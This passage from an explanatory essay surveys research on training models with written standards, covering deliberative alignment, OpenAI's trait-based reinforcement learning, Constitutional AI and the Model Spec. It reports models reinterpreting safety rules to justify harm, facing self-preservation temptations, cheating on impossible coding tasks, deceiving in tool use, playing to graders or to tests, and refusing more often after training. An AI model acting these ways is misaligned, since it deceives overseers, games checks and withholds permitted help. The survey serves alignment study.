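| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include reasoning about the specification | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a version of deliberative alignment, but only of its fine-tuning stage. OpenAI's full method adds reinforcement learning, so these figures don't show that training on documents works better than the full method. Li and colleagues also found that the advantage of documents shrank as they increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. At the high end, demonstrations with reasoning nearly eliminated misconduct in Qwen3 without any documents. With documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations for a similar result. The specification dealt directly with self-preservation, the temptation in the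 test, so the method may work less well against temptations the specification doesn't cover.

The researchers compared rules with reasons by writing three specifications around the same five rules. One had only the rules, one explained the values behind each rule, and one split each rule into many detailed subrules. They matched the two longer versions in length and gave all three the same amount of training data. Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct, but they differed more in how well they prevented a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Qwen3 did it 6%, 2% and 0% of the time, respectively.

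This method affects what a model learns from later training, which could be RLHF. It doesn't score outputs, so by itself it isn't value supervision.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a direct test of written standards as a reward. The researchers defined 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own rubric listing what a good answer should do and avoid.

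In one conversation, a user has 50 minutes before an important visitor tours a warehouse, and wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter. Brightening them requires a firmware update, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. The rubric rewards an answer that takes the least risky route, restricts any update to a few robots on their chargers, sets conditions for aborting it and acknowledges the remaining risk. An answer that updated every robot at once would do what the user asked but score badly.

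The team trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One trained entirely on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning mix. For the other, conversations about the traits replaced 5% of that mix. The second model scored 0.61 on new conversations about the traits, and the first scored 0.41.

The researchers then ran 53 evaluations that weren't built from the trait data, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and averaged 9.1 percentage points better across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant. The model also improved on a test of deception in tool use, although the trait training hadn't rewarded good conduct with tools.

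A stricter experiment limited the 5% to conversations about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A general measure of misalignment improved by only 3.7 points, which could be chance. In the reverse experiment, a model whose trait data contained nothing about health or science still improved on health evaluations.

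In another control, the team kept the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait reward produced significant gains on seven. The conversations were therefore not enough without a reward for conduct. This resembles the earlier finding that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons often favoured harmful answers. The control doesn't test RLHF with raters instructed to judge honesty or harm.

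The trait-trained model also refused more often than the baseline: 23.9% of the time versus 13.2% on the alignment evaluations, and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chat. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that both models answered. It matched or beat the baseline on tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

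A model might instead have learned to behave well when it recognises a test. Sixteen of the evaluations used prompts derived from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain was only 3.6 points, which may be a more realistic estimate of the benefit to users.

The training also made the model harder to corrupt. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average health score by 0.25 but the trait-trained model's by 0.12. In another test, fine-tuning to give bad medical advice lowered a trait-trained model's scores on three broader alignment measures much less than it lowered those of a model with no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection in this second test.

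OpenAI didn't release the training data, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. Samyani and Jozdien (*Beneficial Trait RL*, December 2026) built an open version with their own conversations and public task environments. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for 100 steps with GRPO, using 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each. The model improved on the traits in domains left out of training, did better on alignment benchmarks and resisted harmful personas.

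Results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve. Less room to improve would be good news, since it would mean developers' existing training already teaches much of this. If data quality is the obstacle, the method will need harder scenarios and rubrics that capture finer differences as models get better.

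### How written standards compare with human comparisons

A rubric states the reason for a score, so the reward model doesn't have to infer whether raters liked an answer for its honesty or its brevity. It also allows absolute scores, so two letters to the tenant that both contain unlawful threats can both fail, whereas a rater comparing them could only pick one. With GRPO, this alone doesn't improve the policy, because equal scores give every attempt an advantage of zero. But the developer can see from the low average that something is wrong, and can then use a critique and rewrite to get the lawful letter that the policy never produced.

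Scoring against written standards can also cover more of what an agent does, because an AI judge can read thousands of long transcripts of agents' actions in every training run, which human raters can't, provided the developer gives it the transcripts. So far, the best published results come from scoring or imitating conversations, although written standards already address agents' actions, as in the Model Spec's guidance on side effects.

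Writing a principle down doesn't increase the reward for following it. In the trait experiment, the other 95% of training continued as before, and the trait reward didn't directly penalise cheating on those tasks. The model still cheated less on the tests, so the effects of a small share of training can carry over and offset some bad habits. Nobody has shown how long this lasts when training continues and cheating earns more reward.

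The best evidence for written standards is that their effects generalise. Training on health conversations reduced cheating in code, and training on documents about a specification changed how models acted as email agents. Anthropic's chat-based RLHF had carried over to agentic work much less well. But most of the evidence for written standards comes from short tests, unlike the long hacking task in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders.

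### When principles conflict

Honesty can conflict with kindness, and a user's wishes can conflict with a stranger's safety. A list of values doesn't settle such cases, so whoever applies the list has to interpret it. The three psychiatrists who disagreed despite sharing a rubric also had to interpret it.

In Constitutional AI, the number of principles on each side can decide a conflict, because the program draws them at random. Suppose 12 principles favour candour and lead the feedback model to assign a frank answer a probability of 0.9, while four favour gentleness and lead it to assign 0.1. Over many similar comparisons the average label is 0.70, so the frank answer scores 0.85 points higher. If someone adds four near-duplicates of the gentleness principles, the average label falls to 0.58 and the score gap to 0.32. Near-duplicates therefore give their side more weight, and many of the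 principles in the 2022 list were similar.

OpenAI's Model Spec handles some conflicts by ranking instructions in a chain of command, and it includes examples meant to clarify harder ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when the decision is difficult. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* similarly complains that examples in the 2025 version often assumed conveniently simple circumstances.

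OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs something like case law to interpret it. It argues that intelligence alone won't supply the answers, because people disagree about the right trade-offs. This is a fair defence of having a text, but it also means that much of the standard lies in interpretations that outsiders may never see. In the experiment with explained rules, models misused their rules less when they had learned the reasons for them, which suggests a partial remedy.

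### When the judge has the same faults

An AI judge may misread a principle in the same way as the model it scores. In Constitutional AI, the policy and the feedback model both came from Anthropic's series of pretrained models. As with reward models, adding judges doesn't help if they all share the error.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a self-described toy project, tests the extreme case of a model rewarding its own answers without any criteria. A 2-billion-parameter model answered questions about itself and about moral dilemmas, then gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9. Sixty runs from the same starting point produced models with different personas. Some claimed human feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and one praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10".

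The experiment lacked a standard from outside the model, which explicit value supervision adds. A judge with a rubric also has information that the policy lacks. The rubric for the warehouse robots lists the precautions a good answer should include, and checking for them is easier than thinking of them. Developers can also test a judge's assessments against people's. Bai and colleagues used 438 pairs of answers with a known better choice, and OpenAI's health evaluations included rubrics written by physicians. Such checks work less well on conduct that people find hard to evaluate.

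Even a good judge can teach a model to please judges. The o3 snapshots increasingly did what they believed the grader wanted, and a written standard gives such a model a clearer description of what to display. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its task training, and did not find the effect. The training behind o3 was probably much more extensive, so both results can be right.

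### Who writes the text

A company that trains a model on its own written principles decides which values millions of people will encounter. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen their principles ad hoc for research, and thought a wider group should redevelop them. Jagadeesh and colleagues likewise call the 15 traits a starting point for experiments and leave the choice of values to public deliberation.

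OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to the Model Spec, and it has revised the text in response to public criticism. But the company keeps final approval, and the goals in the 2025 version include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI says it makes models follow a chain of command because it doesn't want to train them to disobey instructions based on its own view of what is good for society. That limits the company's power over users in one way, but OpenAI still sets the boundaries on everyone else's instructions.

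Every training method requires developers to choose principles, even if the principles stay hidden. A company that uses human comparisons, for example, selects the raters and writes their instructions, usually without publishing either. Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitution" partly to make this point. Critics can quote and test a published text. OpenAI has released evaluations that measure how well its models follow its Model Spec.

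Publishing principles only helps if they describe the models that matter. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* raises the possibility that a company could publish admirable principles for its public models while training internal ones to serve its own interests. OpenAI didn't plan to release the research model in the Hugging Face incident, so the conduct of internal models already affects outsiders.

### Human feedback inside written standards

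RLHF and explicit value supervision overlap a good deal in practice. If InstructGPT's raters had also applied the detailed harm guidelines from its final evaluations to the training comparisons, InstructGPT would have been trained by RLHF with an explicit standard of conduct.

Constitutional AI, in turn, depended on human feedback throughout. A model trained with RLHF wrote the critiques and revisions, and another RLHF model acted as the judge in the version where the judge reasoned before choosing. People made about 43% of the comparisons used to train the preference model, and crowd workers decided whether the method had succeeded.

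The chat models that developers use as judges today have usually had preference training. If raters taught a model to favour agreement or confident prose, it may apply the same biases when it scores against a rubric, and the developer will see only a score with a principle attached. The remaining difference from human rating is practical, because an AI judge can rescore every stored output when a company rewords its standard, while human raters would have to read them all again.
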